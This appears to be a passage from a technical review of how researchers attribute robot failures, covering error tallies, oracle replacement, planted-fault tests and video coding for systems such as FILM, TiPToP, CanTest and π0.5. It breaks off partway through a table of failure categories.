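Min, Chaplot and colleagues (2021) sorted many more failures in *FILM*. FILM follows instructions such as "put a heated apple on the counter" in a simulated home. Its language module classifies the instruction as one of seven task types, then fills in a template for that type, including the object to pick up. Vision models estimate distances and outline objects in each camera frame, and the system adds the results to a floor map with cells 5 cm wide. If the target isn't on the map yet, a learned search policy proposes where to look. Once the target appears, fixed rules send the agent to the nearest object with the right label.

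FILM completed 25% of its validation episodes in rooms it had trained in and 20% in new rooms. Min and colleagues assigned every failed episode to one of six categories:

| Category | Familiar rooms | New rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Goal object not found | 23.3% | 26.1% |
| Language processing error | 18.5% | 24.5% |
| Object in a closed container | 18.4% | 16.2% |
| Collisions | 7.0% | 11.0% |
| Interaction failures | 7.0% | 8.5% |
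| Others | 25.8% | 13.7% |

Many episodes contained more than one error, so the team assigned each failure with several causes to the first one in a fixed sequence, which can be called the *earliest-error rule*. The sequence is language, then finding the object, then interacting with it, then collisions. If the language module misread the instruction and the agent later collided with furniture ten times, the episode counts as a language error. The sequence is partly a convention for ranking the modules, because it doesn't always match the order of events. An agent can hit a table on its way to an object, before it has tried to pick anything up.

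If the template has "fork" when the user asked for a knife, it would be unfair to blame the search policy for not finding the knife, and the rule avoids this. But the rule also hides later faults. Suppose that, in 100 failed episodes, the language module erred in 25, the search failed in 40, and both went wrong in 10. The table would show 25 language errors and only 30 search failures. Someone using it to decide what to fix might expect a perfect language module to prevent 25 failures, but it could prevent at most 15, because the search also failed in the other 10.

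FILM's table also has no clear place for a referent error. If the language module wrote "fork" for "knife", the episode would count as a language error, but so would one with the wrong destination or a missing slicing step. None of the six categories describes an agent that picks up a fork because the vision models labelled it as a knife. The rules would send the agent to the fork, and picking it up would presumably move the agent on to its next step, because FILM treats a change in the camera image as a sign that an action worked.

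Tallies for code-writing pipelines have similar problems. Huang and colleagues sorted VoxPoser's errors into specification, perception and dynamics, but this sorting depended on which modules each system had. A list of causes without counts can be even more misleading. In *Enhancing Robustness in Language-Driven Robotics*, Garrabé, Teixeira and colleagues (2024) tested a baseline modelled on Code as Policies on 150 simulated fetching tasks, and it failed 11 of them. They name two main causes, a lack of grounding between the language model and its surroundings and an inability to recover from failed grasps. However, they had programmed the simulated gripper to fail 10% of the time. That alone would produce about 15 failures in 150 tasks with one grasp each, so the programmed gripper failures could account for all 11.

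### How TiPToP finds and moves an object

A more recent tally comes from Shen, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *TiPToP*. TiPToP is a tabletop system that its developers assembled from existing models, without training any of them on robot data. One of their examples is the instruction "serve peanut butter crackers on each tray". Two packs of the right crackers lie among similar snacks, and a soda can stands in the way of one pack. The system works through these steps:

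1. A camera on the robot's wrist takes one pair of stereo images. The robot takes no more pictures after this.
2. A depth model estimates the distance to each point in the image, which gives a three-dimensional cloud of points. A second model, M2T2, proposes ways to grasp things anywhere in the cloud, without knowing which object is which.
3. At the same time, a VLM, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, receives the image and the instruction. In a single reply, it returns a name and a bounding box for each object and a formal goal. Here the goal is On(crackers_right, tray_right) ∧ On(crackers_left, tray_left), where ∧ means "and".
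4. A segmentation model traces the object inside each box. TiPToP uses these outlines to cut the cloud into separate objects. By default it wraps each one in a *convex hull*, the tightest shape around it that has no dents, and assigns each proposed grasp to the object nearest its point of contact.
5. A planner called cuTAMP lists sequences of picks and places that would achieve the goal. For each sequence it tries many grasps, placements and arm positions in parallel. The shortest sequences fail because the can blocks every grasp on one pack, so the planner settles on a longer one that moves the can first. A motion planner then computes a path without collisions.
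6. The controller follows the path to within about 5 mm. If the crackers slip out of the gripper, the robot carries on regardless.

Most of these steps produce output that a person can check. For a referent error, the most important output is the VLM's reply in step 3, because every later step uses its names and boxes without verifying them.

### TiPToP's 55 failures

TiPToP's developers ran 173 trials to find out where it fails, separately from their comparison of it with the end-to-end model π0.5. For each trial they put a random set of objects on the table in random positions and wrote a suitable instruction. In 52 trials there was one object to move and no distractors. The other 121 included distractors. In 50 of these, the instruction was to put the smallest object into or onto a container, while other instructions referred to "the red thing" or all the non-fruit food. The team judged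 success by eye and used logs and visualisations to trace each failure to one module.

| Module | Failures | Share of the 55 | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasping | 31 | 56% | The gripper missed the object or held it badly |
| Scene completion | 13 | 24% | The hull misrepresented the object's shape, causing collisions |
| VLM | 6 | 11% | The model misdetected an object or drew a wrong box |
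| Planning | 5 | 9% | cuTAMP found no workable plan in time |

The VLM made only 6 errors in 173 trials (3.5%). With so few errors, the true rate is uncertain, and a standard 95% interval runs from about 1.6% to 7.4%. The VLM's share of the failures also depends on the rest of the robot. Shen and colleagues expect that many of the grasping failures would disappear if the robot could look again and retry. If all 31 grasping failures disappeared, the VLM's share would rise from 11% to 25%, even though it made the same number of errors.

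We can't calculate the rate of referent errors from this table. Some of the six VLM errors may have been missed objects or badly fitting boxes, which don't necessarily lead the robot to pick the wrong object. A robot can also pick up the wrong object when the VLM has made no mistake. For example, if the marker and the screwdriver are touching, TiPToP might assign a grasp to the marker because the contact point is nearest to it, even though the gripper will close on the screwdriver. That would probably count as a grasping failure.

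Failures are also harder to assign to a single module than the four rows suggest. Because a convex hull is often bigger than the object inside it, two objects can appear to overlap before the robot has moved anything. The developers changed cuTAMP to ignore these false collisions at the start. If cuTAMP still runs out of time on a crowded table, the cause might be the planner's search or the shapes it received.

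### Three outputs in one reply

The four-line program that fetches a marker produces the phrase and the box in separate steps, so a reader can tell a goal error from a perception error in its log. In TiPToP, a single VLM call sets the goal and draws the boxes. Shen and colleagues describe the "VLM error" category in terms of detection, but a wrong formal goal would come from the same call and fits no other category. The published count therefore doesn't show how many of the six errors were goal errors and how many were perception errors.

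Could someone divide them by going back to the VLM's replies? Sometimes the reply would make it easy. Suppose the instruction is "put the marker in the tray" and the robot puts the screwdriver there. These are invented replies that would produce that result:

| Name in the marker's box | Name in the screwdriver's box | Goal | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| marker | screwdriver | On(screwdriver, tray) | Goal error |
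| screwdriver | marker | On(marker, tray) | Perception error |
| (no box) | marker | On(marker, tray) | Unclear |

The first two rows correspond to Robot B and Robot A from the label-swap example, and the reply distinguishes them, as an interface should. The last row is harder to interpret because the developers instruct the VLM to leave out objects that are irrelevant to the task. The marker may be missing because the model failed to detect it, or because the model had already chosen the screwdriver and left the marker out as irrelevant.

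The prompt also tells the VLM to name objects in a way that suits the task. If the instruction mentions a red apple, the apple's name should include "red". This helps the system match names to the goal, but it means that the names aren't an independent record of what the model perceived. In 50 of the team's trials, for example, the instruction was to move the smallest object. The VLM might name the second-smallest block "smallest_block" and return the goal On(smallest_block, box). The goal would match the instruction and the bounding box would fit a real block, but the model would have picked the wrong block when it named the objects. The reply wouldn't show whether the model misjudged the sizes or never compared them.

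Stored replies would therefore allow a partial split. The developers could get a cleaner one by asking for the list of objects in a separate call that leaves out the instruction, so that the names could not depend on the task. But that would change the system, and the new call might not make the same mistakes.

### Reviewers who could check the simulator

*Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (Wang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) uses better evidence and describes its procedure in more detail. It examines a simulated kitchen robot that has to move between work areas. A language model, Kimi K3, receives the camera images and issues one short instruction at a time. A VLA carries out each instruction, controlling both the wheels and the arm. As with SayCan, a readable plan directs a network that isn't readable. The team ran 20 tasks five times each, and the robot failed in 81 of the 100 episodes.

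For each failure, reviewers had the video, the planner's history, the robot's own states and the simulator's record of where every object was. The robot had no access to the simulator's record while it worked, but reviewers could use it to establish what happened, including which object was in the gripper. Someone investigating a real robot has to work that out from the video.

The reviewers compared the expected result of each subtask with the recorded state and marked each mismatch as a candidate error. They dropped an error if the robot completed the affected subtask within its next three replanning attempts or corrected the error later. From the remaining errors, they chose the earliest one that prevented success. Codex, an AI coding agent, proposed labels by diagnosing each episode three times, and the human reviewers checked its proposals against the record.

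Wang and colleagues' version of the earliest-error rule can classify a failure differently from FILM's. Suppose the planner first requests the screwdriver, then corrects the request to the marker, and the arm drops the marker behind the bench. If the first error always determines the category, this is a planning failure. Under Wang and colleagues' rule, it is a manipulation failure because the robot recovered from the planning error.

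They attributed 17 of the 81 failures to planning, 21 to navigation and the position of the base, and 43 to manipulation. To test how consistent the labels were, three reviewers independently classified 30 of the failures into these three categories. They agreed unanimously on 26. The team also reports *Fleiss' kappa*, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{P - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

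Here $P$ is the proportion of reviewer pairs that agree, averaged over the episodes, and $P_e$ is the proportion expected if the reviewers assigned labels at random, with each label used as often as it actually was. If two of the three reviewers agreed in each of the four disputed episodes, then $P = (26 + 4 \times \tfrac{1}{3})/30 \approx 0.91$. The sample contained 7 planning, 8 navigation and 15 manipulation failures, so $P_e$ is about 0.38. Kappa is then about 0.86, the value the team reports.

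In a second test, reviewers used eleven finer labels without knowing which version of the system they were looking at. They all agreed on 24 of 30 episodes, and kappa was 0.79. Most disagreements were between closely related problems, such as putting an object in the wrong place and dropping it on the way.

That is high agreement for a judgement about causes. It shows that people who apply the same rule to the same evidence usually reach the same answer, but the rule may not identify the cause that matters most for repair. If the reviewers could see Codex's proposals during the test, that might also explain some of the agreement.

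The scheme has no category for perception. If Kimi K3 mistakes the screwdriver for the marker in the camera image and tells the VLA to pick up the object on the left, the failure counts as planning. If Kimi K3 correctly asks for the marker but the VLA reaches for the screwdriver, the failure counts as manipulation. Wang and colleagues also count errors in locating the target as manipulation failures. One of the eleven finer labels covers choosing the wrong place to put an object, but none covers picking up the wrong object. The reviewers could probably have identified wrong-object cases reliably using the simulator's record, but the published categories don't separate them.

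### False reports and vague questions

In some pipelines, the perception component responds to queries from the planner, so its mistakes reach the planner as text. *REPLAN* (Skreta, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) presents one such system. When an action fails, a language model queries a VLM about what is wrong with the scene and revises its plan based on the responses. The paper describes several failures in enough detail to follow the exchange. These individual examples show how errors can pass between components, but not how often they do.

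In one example, the robot has to put a red cube on a crate that has room for only one cube, and a yellow cube is already there. The robot fails, and the planner queries the VLM about the cause. The first wrong output is the VLM's report. Its answers all mention that the robot is holding the red cube, but none identifies the yellow cube as the obstacle. With no better information, the planner concludes that the robot can't place the red cube because it is holding it.

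A wrong-object error can also arise when a language model summarises the VLM's answers. In one case, a kettle stands in front of a microwave that the robot needs to open. The system collects five answers from the VLM, of which three identify the kettle as the problem, one identifies a cabinet door and one is inconclusive. The language model's summary selects the cabinet door, so the robot manipulates the cabinet and never moves the kettle. The VLM was mostly right, but a reviewer would have blamed it if the log had kept only the summary.

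A third case ends in a referent error. The robot has to put the cube that matches the crate's colour on the crate. The plan describes the right cube, but the language model sends the VLM only the question "Which cube has the same colour?", with no mention of the crate. The VLM gives a garbled answer, and the robot puts the wrong cube on the crate. Under the earliest-error rule, the fault lies with the question, because the reference to the crate was lost between the language model and the VLM. It isn't clearly a goal error, since the plan was right, or clearly a perception error, since the question left out the comparison with the crate. The log can't show whether the VLM would have answered a complete question correctly.

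Vague outputs complicate log analysis because a reviewer looks for the first wrong output, and a vague one may be true but incomplete. Garrabé and colleagues describe a planning fault of this type. To plug in a charger, a robot must hold it by the plug. If the plan's step is only "grasp the charger", the robot can follow it exactly and still be unable to do the next step. They note that such errors are hard to recover from because the step appears to have succeeded. A reviewer who checks each step against its own description would find nothing wrong until the robot reaches the socket.

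### If the first error had not happened

A log that identifies the first wrong output doesn't reveal whether the run would otherwise have succeeded. An episode that goes wrong during planning may never reach the grasp that would also have failed. Wang and colleagues have some evidence on this, because they later improved their robot and ran it again from the same 100 starting situations. They gave the planner worked examples and a visual memory, and added tools for correcting the position of the base and the arm. Successes rose from 19 to 47. The original failures turned out as follows:

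| Original failure | Now succeeded | Planning failure | Navigation failure | Manipulation failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning (17) | 9 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Navigation (21) | 12 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Manipulation (43) | 9 | 0 | 0 | 34 |

Of the 17 episodes that first failed in planning, 16 no longer did with the improved robot, but only 9 of those 16 succeeded. The other 7 failed for another reason, usually in manipulation. These counts don't show what better planning alone would achieve, because the improved robot had all the improvements together, and some of the 9 successes may also have needed the help with the arm. Two episodes that had originally succeeded also failed the second time. Isolating the effect of one wrong output would require correcting that output alone and rerunning the episode.

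It is also hard to tell from a log why a component made its mistake. In the example of the blocked crate, the VLM may have failed to recognise the yellow cube, which better vision would fix, or it may have run out of room before mentioning it, which a longer reply limit would fix. Skreta and colleagues point out that GPT-4V, the model they used for this task, had a severe limit on reply length, and that many of its explanations broke off partway. One of them ends with "the robot is holding the red cube, which is currently".

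## Replacing one component at a time

*Oracle replacement* can test whether a wrong output in the log caused a failure. An engineer takes the failed run, replaces one component's output with a correct one, and reruns the rest of the system unchanged. If the robot now succeeds, the wrong output was a cause of the failure, in the sense that the failure would not have happened without it.

Suppose the detector in the four-line program received the phrase "marker" but put its box on the screwdriver. The engineer draws a box around the marker by hand, passes it to line 2 and lets the program continue. If the arm fetches the marker, the detector's box caused the error. If the arm still fetches the screwdriver, something later in the program is wrong too, perhaps the computed position.

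The engineer should also rerun the program without replacing any component. If the gripper slips on one attempt in ten, a run that failed because of a slip will usually succeed the second time, whether or not the engineer replaces the detector.

### Two faults at once

The test is harder to interpret when two components are faulty. Suppose the language model wrote "tool" instead of "marker", and the detector also mistakes screwdrivers for markers. The screwdriver is the only tool on the bench. There are four versions of the run:

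| Phrase | Detector | Robot fetches |
|---|---|---|
| "tool" | faulty | screwdriver |
| "marker" | faulty | screwdriver |
| "tool" | corrected | screwdriver |
| "marker" | corrected | marker |

Neither correction helps alone, because the faulty detector boxes the screwdriver even when the phrase correctly asks for a marker, and a perfect detector boxes the screwdriver when the phrase wrongly asks for a tool. An engineer who corrects the phrase and then the detector will see the robot succeed only after the second correction, and will credit the detector with the whole improvement. An engineer who starts with the detector will credit the phrase. The wrong phrase is a goal error and the wrong box is a perception error, so the order of the tests could determine which kind of error the engineer reports.

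Let $v(S)$ be the success rate after someone corrects the set of components $S$. For two components $a$ and $b$, the part of the improvement that appears only when both are correct is

$$I = v(\{a,b\}) - v(\{a\}) - v(\{b\}) + v(\varnothing).$$

In the example, $I = 1 - 0 - 0 + 0 = 1$, so the entire improvement depends on making both repairs. The *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory, averages each component's credit over the possible orders of replacement. Here it gives each component half, which is a reasonable way to divide the credit but doesn't show that neither repair improves the result alone.

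The table also assumes that a correct detector boxes whatever the phrase names. If the engineer instead supplies a box around the object the user wanted, the robot succeeds even though the phrase still reads "tool". This replacement makes up for the language model's error as well as the detector's, so the engineer would attribute both faults to the detector. Before running the test, the engineer has to decide whether "correct" means correct for the input the component received or for the user's request.

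### People as the oracle

*On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2017) gives an early and detailed account of these difficulties in an image captioning system with three components. A visual detector lists words for what is in the picture, with a score for each. A language model, which never receives the picture, turns the words into 500 candidate captions. A reranker compares the candidates with the picture and picks one. Other researchers had already replaced components with people to measure how much each one's imperfections reduced the system's performance. Nushi and colleagues wanted to know which repairs would help most.

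Online workers corrected each component's output for 1,000 images. They added and removed words in the detector's lists, struck out captions that were ungrammatical or made no sense, and chose the best of the reranker's top ten captions. The system then continued from the corrected output, and workers rated the final captions.

| Corrected component | Satisfactory captions | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|
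| None | 57.8% | |
| Visual detector | 68.0% | 18% |
| Language model | 59.3% | 3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% | 27% |
| All three | 86.9% | 50% |

The system's designers had expected improving the detector to matter more than improving the reranker, but it did not. Even so, for 19.2% of the images, the workers found no good caption among the top ten, so no reranker could have picked one.

One caption mentioned a blender that wasn't in the picture. The detector had listed "blender" with a low score of 0.57, the language model had written an implausible sentence around it, and the reranker had chosen that sentence despite the low score. This is a case of component entanglement, because nobody could say how much each component contributed to the mistake.

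Correcting a component could also make the result worse, a problem called *non-monotonic error*. For a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector had wrongly listed a computer. After workers removed "computer", the language model gave too low a probability to a teddy bear in glasses and produced a worse caption, about a person. Correcting the detector's verbs slightly lowered the share of satisfactory captions, from 57.8% to 57.1%. Correcting only the nouns raised it to 69.1%, slightly higher than correcting both nouns and verbs.

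The two label swaps described earlier would have the same effect on a robot. A robot with both swaps always fetches the right object, but it starts to fetch the wrong object if only one swap is corrected. An engineer who judged the detector by this test would conclude that accurate labels cause referent errors.

In the captioning results, the gains from the three separate corrections add up to 27.5 percentage points, close to the 29.1 points from correcting everything. The entanglement that is clear in individual captions is therefore almost invisible in the average, presumably because corrections that help each other in some pictures interfere in others. Attributing a particular failure requires rerunning that case.

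### FILM with true inputs

Robot researchers have run similar tests in simulators, which can supply correct outputs without hired workers. Min and colleagues gave FILM, their household agent, the simulator's true distances and true object outlines and labels in place of the vision models' estimates. They then also gave it the true reading of each instruction. The table shows the percentage of episodes that FILM completed:

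| True inputs | Familiar rooms | New rooms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.63 | 20.10 |
| Outlines and labels | 34.02 | 29.35 |
| Distances | 26.59 | 30.73 |
| Outlines, labels and distances | 43.22 | 55.05 |
| All of these and the instruction | 47.44 | 62.48 |

In new rooms, true outlines and labels added about 9 points, true distances added about 11, and the two together added 35. The formula above gives $I \approx 15$ points, so a large part of the gain required both corrections. This makes sense because FILM needs the right label to identify an object on its map and the right distance to place it.

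How much true distances help FILM in familiar rooms depends on whether its outlines and labels are corrected first. True distances added just 2 points when FILM used the vision model's own outlines and labels, but 9 points when it had true ones. Min and colleagues conclude from the 2-point gain that distance estimates hold the system back only in new rooms, but that conclusion depends on correcting distances first.

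The researchers corrected the language last, so the 7-point gain from that correction in new rooms assumes perfect vision. In their failure tally, they attributed about 20% of all episodes there to language errors, which would suggest a larger gain, but many of those episodes probably also contained a later fault. Even with all the true inputs, FILM failed in more than a third of episodes in new rooms.

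These runs don't measure referent errors. True labels would stop FILM from picking up a fork that its vision models had mislabeled as a knife, but they also reveal small objects that the models would have missed, and both improvements raise the same success rate.

Engineers without a simulator can make real improvements instead. Wang and colleagues did this for their kitchen robot, and its success rate rose from 18% to 49% on starting conditions that weren't used in the diagnosis, so the diagnosis was a useful guide to repair. But the team added the fixes in sequence, and the improvement credited to each depends on the fixes already in place, just as it does with oracles.

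### When a perfect component changes little

In *CAPE*, Raman, Cohen and colleagues (2022) compared their own planner with a version of SayCan that used perfect feasibility estimates instead of its value functions. They tested this version of SayCan on 100 household tasks in VirtualHome, a simulator that can check whether each action is possible. Human judges rated only 28.9% of its plans as correct, and 22.6% when the feasibility estimates included some random errors.

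Perfect estimates therefore still left more than 70% of the plans wrong. Raman and colleagues blame the way the estimates restrict the planner's choices. A robot with a full gripper, for example, can't pick up the marker until it puts something down. If the language model gives "put down the cup" a low score as a step towards fetching a marker, the planner will choose some other feasible step and may never free its gripper. As with the rag-covered marker, the feasibility estimates are correct but the combined scores still lead to the wrong choice. (An older planner with no feasibility check produced correct plans 38.2% of the time, though it differed from SayCan in other ways too.)

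The comparison between perfect and noisy estimates is less informative than it looks. Raman and colleagues gave the noisy estimates a 6% chance of misjudging whether a single action is possible. That was roughly the share of the original SayCan's runs in which the value functions had caused a wrong plan. But the two rates aren't comparable, because a planner makes many such judgements in a run and most don't affect the outcome. The researchers also tried both versions on a Boston Dynamics Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm. There, 28.3% of plans were correct with perfect estimates and 16.7% with noisy ones. That test covered only six tasks in two rooms, and the judges often disagreed about which plans were correct.

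Raman and colleagues assumed that every skill works perfectly once the planner has chosen it, so none of this addresses the harder kind of referent error in SayCan, where the plan names the marker but the arm goes to the screwdriver.

An oracle can also leave out information that the real component would have supplied. In *VLABench*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024) ran two versions of VoxPoser, the code-writing pipeline. One received the correct object labels from the simulator, and the other used GPT-4V, which made mistakes but had the image. The version with correct labels did slightly better on tasks that depended on understanding a request or reasoning about it, but much worse on tasks that depended on where things were, such as taking the toy to the right of another toy. The researchers suggest that the labels identified the objects without giving the planner enough information about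 their positions.

This is consistent with what VoxPoser's developers, Huang and colleagues, found: most of its errors on a real robot came from perception, and a more robust perception pipeline could improve the system. A better pipeline would supply accurate labels and accurate positions. Zhang and colleagues' oracle improved the labels but removed some of the spatial information, so comparing their two versions doesn't measure the effect of imperfect perception.

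Their scores also mix the choice of object with the rest of the task. Correct choices of objects and containers count for 20% of the score, and completed steps count for the other 80%:

$$PS = 0.2\,\frac{n_{\text{correct}}}{N} + 0.8\,\frac{m_{\text{done}}}{M}$$

Here $n_{\text{correct}}$ is the number of correct choices out of $N$, and $m_{\text{done}}$ is the number of completed steps out of $M$. A higher average score could come from choosing fewer wrong objects or from better grasping. Zhang and colleagues report that VoxPoser's grasps often failed.

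### One blamed capability per failure

CanTest, the method in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, uses oracle replacement to attribute individual failures automatically. The researchers applied it to three agents that follow written directions through simulated homes. An agent fails if it stops too far from its target or takes too many steps. CanTest's oracles for the four capabilities come from different sources:

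- For perception, an image-tagging model called RAM supplies the expected objects and boxes.
- For memory, the standard is a record of what was in view at each earlier step.
- For planning, a navigation program with a map of the whole building supplies a near-optimal route.
- For decision, the expected action is the next one in the agent's own plan.

CanTest first looks for outputs that differ too much from these standards. A language model scores the similarity of the descriptions for perception and memory. CanTest then returns to the moment $t$ of each error, replaces the output of the capability $C_x$ that made it, and lets the agent continue from there. If $\tau$ is the original run and $\tau^{(C_x,t)}$ is the rerun, the error counts as a cause when

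$$\tau \text{ fails and } \tau^{(C_x,t)} \text{ succeeds.}$$

If several errors pass this test, CanTest attributes the failure to the earliest. Its earliest-error rule is stricter than FILM's because it excludes errors that made no difference to the outcome.

To check their oracles, the researchers repaired the failures by replacing the blamed capability's output, and they counted how often the agent then succeeded:

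| Agent | Perception | Memory | Planning | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ApexNav | 84.4% | 81.3% | 87.1% | 95.1% |
| MGDM | 83.5% | 82.4% | 86.4% | 94.9% |
| Mem2Ego | 85.8% | 83.6% | 89.7% | 96.7% |

The researchers take these rates as evidence that the oracles are accurate. But CanTest identifies a capability as the cause only if replacing its output has already made the failed run succeed. If the repair repeated the same replacement under the same conditions, every rate would be 100%. The repairs must therefore have differed from the original reruns, perhaps through randomness or because the researchers replaced more than one output, but the description of the test doesn't make clear which. Because CanTest had selected these cases on the basis that a replacement worked, the rates suggest that the oracles' outputs are usable, but they aren't independent evidence that CanTest identified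 the right capability.

CanTest's definition also fails to identify a source for some failures, although the researchers state that every failure has exactly one. In the workbench example with the wrong phrase and the faulty detector, no single replacement makes the run succeed. The set of causes is therefore empty, so there is no earliest cause to pick.

A plan can be correct for the task or correct given what the agent had perceived, and the planning oracle supplies the first kind. If an agent keeps mistaking a blue door for the green one in its directions, correcting its perception at a single step may not help, because it will make the same mistake at the next step. Replacing its plan with a route to the green door might make the run succeed, and the failure would then be attributed to planning even though the fault was in perception. The decision oracle avoids this problem because it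 compares each action with the agent's own plan.

RAM can also be wrong. If it tagged a screwdriver as a marker, an agent that labelled the screwdriver correctly would appear to have made a perception error. The rerun reduces this risk somewhat, since a wrong tag is less likely to make a failed run succeed. The simulated homes came with room and object labels, which the researchers used to write the directions. Those labels would have been a more direct standard for judging perception.

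A simulator can easily return to moment $t$ by restoring every object to its exact position. On a real workbench, the arm may already have knocked the marker to the floor. The researchers acknowledge that their oracles wouldn't transfer directly to physical robots and suggest having people check a few important outputs.

### Planting a fault to see who finds it

Researchers can independently check a fault-finding method by planting a hidden fault and seeing whether the method finds it. *RoboDx* (Dan, 2026) did this with the software that steers a simulated wheeled robot. It tested AI coding agents, not oracle replacement, but the results are relevant to both.

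One of Dan's examples has two planted faults. The first makes the robot steer back towards its route ten times too weakly, and the second removes a speed limit that slows the robot while it turns. The robot fails 6 of 21 test drives with only the weak steering, none with only the missing limit, and 16 with both.

At least 10 of those 16 drives fail only when both faults are present, so correcting either fault would make them succeed. In the workbench example, by contrast, neither correction helped. Oracle replacement would find two causes for each of these drives, and a rule that allows only one cause per failure would leave the other fault in the software.

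Coding agents often left a fault in place too. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 produced repairs that passed every hidden test on 49 of 50 tasks with two faults, but only 17 of those repairs removed both. None of the remaining faults caused a failure alone. In more than half of these cases, the fault was a setting whose correct value wasn't in the documentation, so Opus may have noticed some of them but had no basis for changing them. Still, a robot that works again after one repair may have a second fault that could contribute to a failure if the first returns.

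Dan also hid the code and asked Opus to choose a limited number of measurements of the faulty robot, then diagnose it from a list of possible causes. Opus named both faults on 10 of the 50 tasks, though the prompt didn't say there could be two. In a separate test, Dan gave Opus a fixed set of measurements and the simulator's prediction for every possible cause, and Opus was right on all 50. With the same measurements but no predictions, it was right on 3. The measurements contained enough information, but to use it Opus needed to know how the robot would behave under each possible cause. Oracle replacement provides this kind of information by rerunning the system.

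Other planted-fault studies have different aims. *Modular Fault Diagnosis Framework for Complex Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) describes monitoring software for driverless shuttles. When the researchers injected a sensor failure, several monitors raised an alarm about the same fault unless the software accounted for dependencies between parts. *BT-Agent* (2026) injects faults into a robot's skills, including some where the skill reports success without finishing, to test whether the agent in charge checks the outcome.

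False reports of success also occur without anyone planting them. *DeepInsight II* (2026) describes an episode on a physical robot in which the task failed at the handoff between two modules, although both reported success. The robot's estimate of its own position had drifted, which used up most of the margin for error that the next module relied on. An automated diagnosis traced the failure to the handoff. Of eight episodes, three failed or only partly succeeded, and the diagnosis agreed with human judges about the handoff in two of those three.

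Nobody appears to have published the equivalent test for grounding, though it would be simple to set up in a pipeline. An engineer could swap "marker" and "screwdriver" in the detector for some runs and in the language model's phrase for others. Someone who doesn't know which component was altered in each run would then diagnose the failures. Until someone does this, the case for using oracle replacement to attribute referent errors rests mostly on reasoning.

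### What there is to replace in an end-to-end policy

Nushi and colleagues' method requires components with clear inputs and outputs, and people must be able to read the outputs. An end-to-end policy meets neither condition between its camera images and its movements. If π0.5 reaches for the screwdriver with no subtask text, an engineer has no box to redraw and no phrase to correct.

The engineer could replace the policy's final output by steering the arm to the marker, but this would succeed whatever had gone wrong inside the network, so it would not identify the cause. The engineer could also change the input, for example by taking the screwdriver off the bench. If the robot then fetches the marker, the screwdriver's presence contributed to the error, but the network could have either misidentified it as a marker or selected it despite recognizing it as a screwdriver.

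Researchers can overwrite a network's internal activity, but supplying the correct values is harder than drawing a correct box around the marker. They don't know which thousands of numbers should represent "the marker is here" at a given layer of π0.5, and they can't be sure that the later layers use those numbers to choose a target. If a policy outputs its target before it acts, the engineer can at least replace that output.

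Systems that combine a planner with a VLA allow a partial test. In Wang and colleagues' robot, an engineer could replace the planner's instruction with "pick up the marker" and rerun the VLA. If the robot now succeeds, the fault was in the instruction. If it still picks up the screwdriver, the fault is somewhere in the VLA, but the test can't show where.

Wang and colleagues also added a separate detector that finds the named target and moves the gripper towards it. If this correction moves the gripper from the screwdriver to the marker, it shows that the VLA was heading for the wrong place, but not whether the VLA mistook the screwdriver for the marker or recognised the marker and missed it by a few centimetres.

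## Sorting the failures of end-to-end policies from video

An end-to-end policy that outputs no subtask leaves no phrase or box to check, so investigators work mostly from video, sorting the failed runs into categories. Some categories describe behaviour, such as "wrong object", and others describe causes, such as "perception" or "language grounding". Footage is good evidence of behaviour but much weaker evidence of causes.

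### Twenty failures in twenty trials

In *APT*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) proposed a training method in which a VLA's action expert learns from images and movements alone before it receives any language. They compared the resulting policy with π0.5 on a real arm. In one test, each policy received two tasks in a single instruction, such as putting a red tea bag in a box and closing it, then putting a pepper on a blue plate. Both policies had seen all the objects in training.

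| Outcome | π0.5 | APT |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 0 | 13 |
| Error in identifying the task | 12 | 2 |
| Error in finding the target within the task | 8 | 4 |
| Physical error | 0 | 1 |

The team classified all 20 of π0.5's failures as language-related. In 12 of them, the robot did the wrong task or switched tasks at the wrong time. In the other 8, it got the target wrong within a task.

The best evidence that language was the problem comes from a separate test rather than the footage. When the researchers gave the two tasks as separate instructions, one after the other, π0.5 did about as well as the APT policy. It did almost as well when they reworded the instructions or swapped objects between the tasks. So π0.5 could generally find and handle these objects, and combining the instructions made it do worse.

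The split between the 12 and the 8 is less reliable. π0.5 typically tried to put everything into the box, including the pepper, and never moved on to the plate. One coder could classify this as failing to start the second task, and another as wrongly including the pepper among the targets of the first.

The team's clearest referent error comes from a different test, in which the robot had to push aside objects packed tightly around the target before it could grasp anything. The training demonstrations for this test included an eggplant but no grape, and π0.5 often confused the target grape with an eggplant of similar colour. It completed 4 of 10 trials with the grape, and 3 of 10 against an unfamiliar background.

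Xu and colleagues attribute the confusion to weak grounding, but that term covers both kinds of error. The robot may have mistaken the eggplant for a grape, which would be a perception error. Or it may have told the two apart but reached for the purple object anyway, perhaps because colour was enough to identify the right object in training, which would be a goal error. Either way, the video shows an arm moving to an eggplant and closing on it. More footage of the same kind may not help, for the same reason that it couldn't separate the two robots with swapped labels.

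The researchers also explain one behaviour in two ways. In some trials, π0.5 pushed the neighbouring objects away until the target was in plain view and then kept pushing. In their case studies, they conclude that the robot could see the target but had difficulty moving on to the next step. In their failure analysis, they cite the same behaviour as a sign of weak grounding, and the video is compatible with both explanations.

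Counting the failures is much easier. In a simulated version of the task, the team scored whether the robot followed the instruction separately from whether it finished the job. With familiar objects, π0.5 followed the instruction in 98% of trials and succeeded in 84%. With unfamiliar objects and surroundings, those rates fell to 62% and 50%. The difference between the two rates hardly changed (14 points, then 12), so nearly all of the decline in success came from not following the instruction.

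### What separates perception from language?

In *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation*, Zhang, Qi and Zheng (2025) did a larger study of four policies, on a real two-armed robot and in simulation. They replayed the logs and multi-camera video of failed trials and annotated 180 failures using an earliest-error rule.

| Category | Share of failures |
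|---|---|
| Approach or grasp | 32% |
| Release or placement | 18% |
| Drift during a long movement | 15% |
| Instruction adherence | 10% |
| Perception misalignment | 9% |
| Timing inconsistency | 6% |
| Language grounding gaps | 6% |

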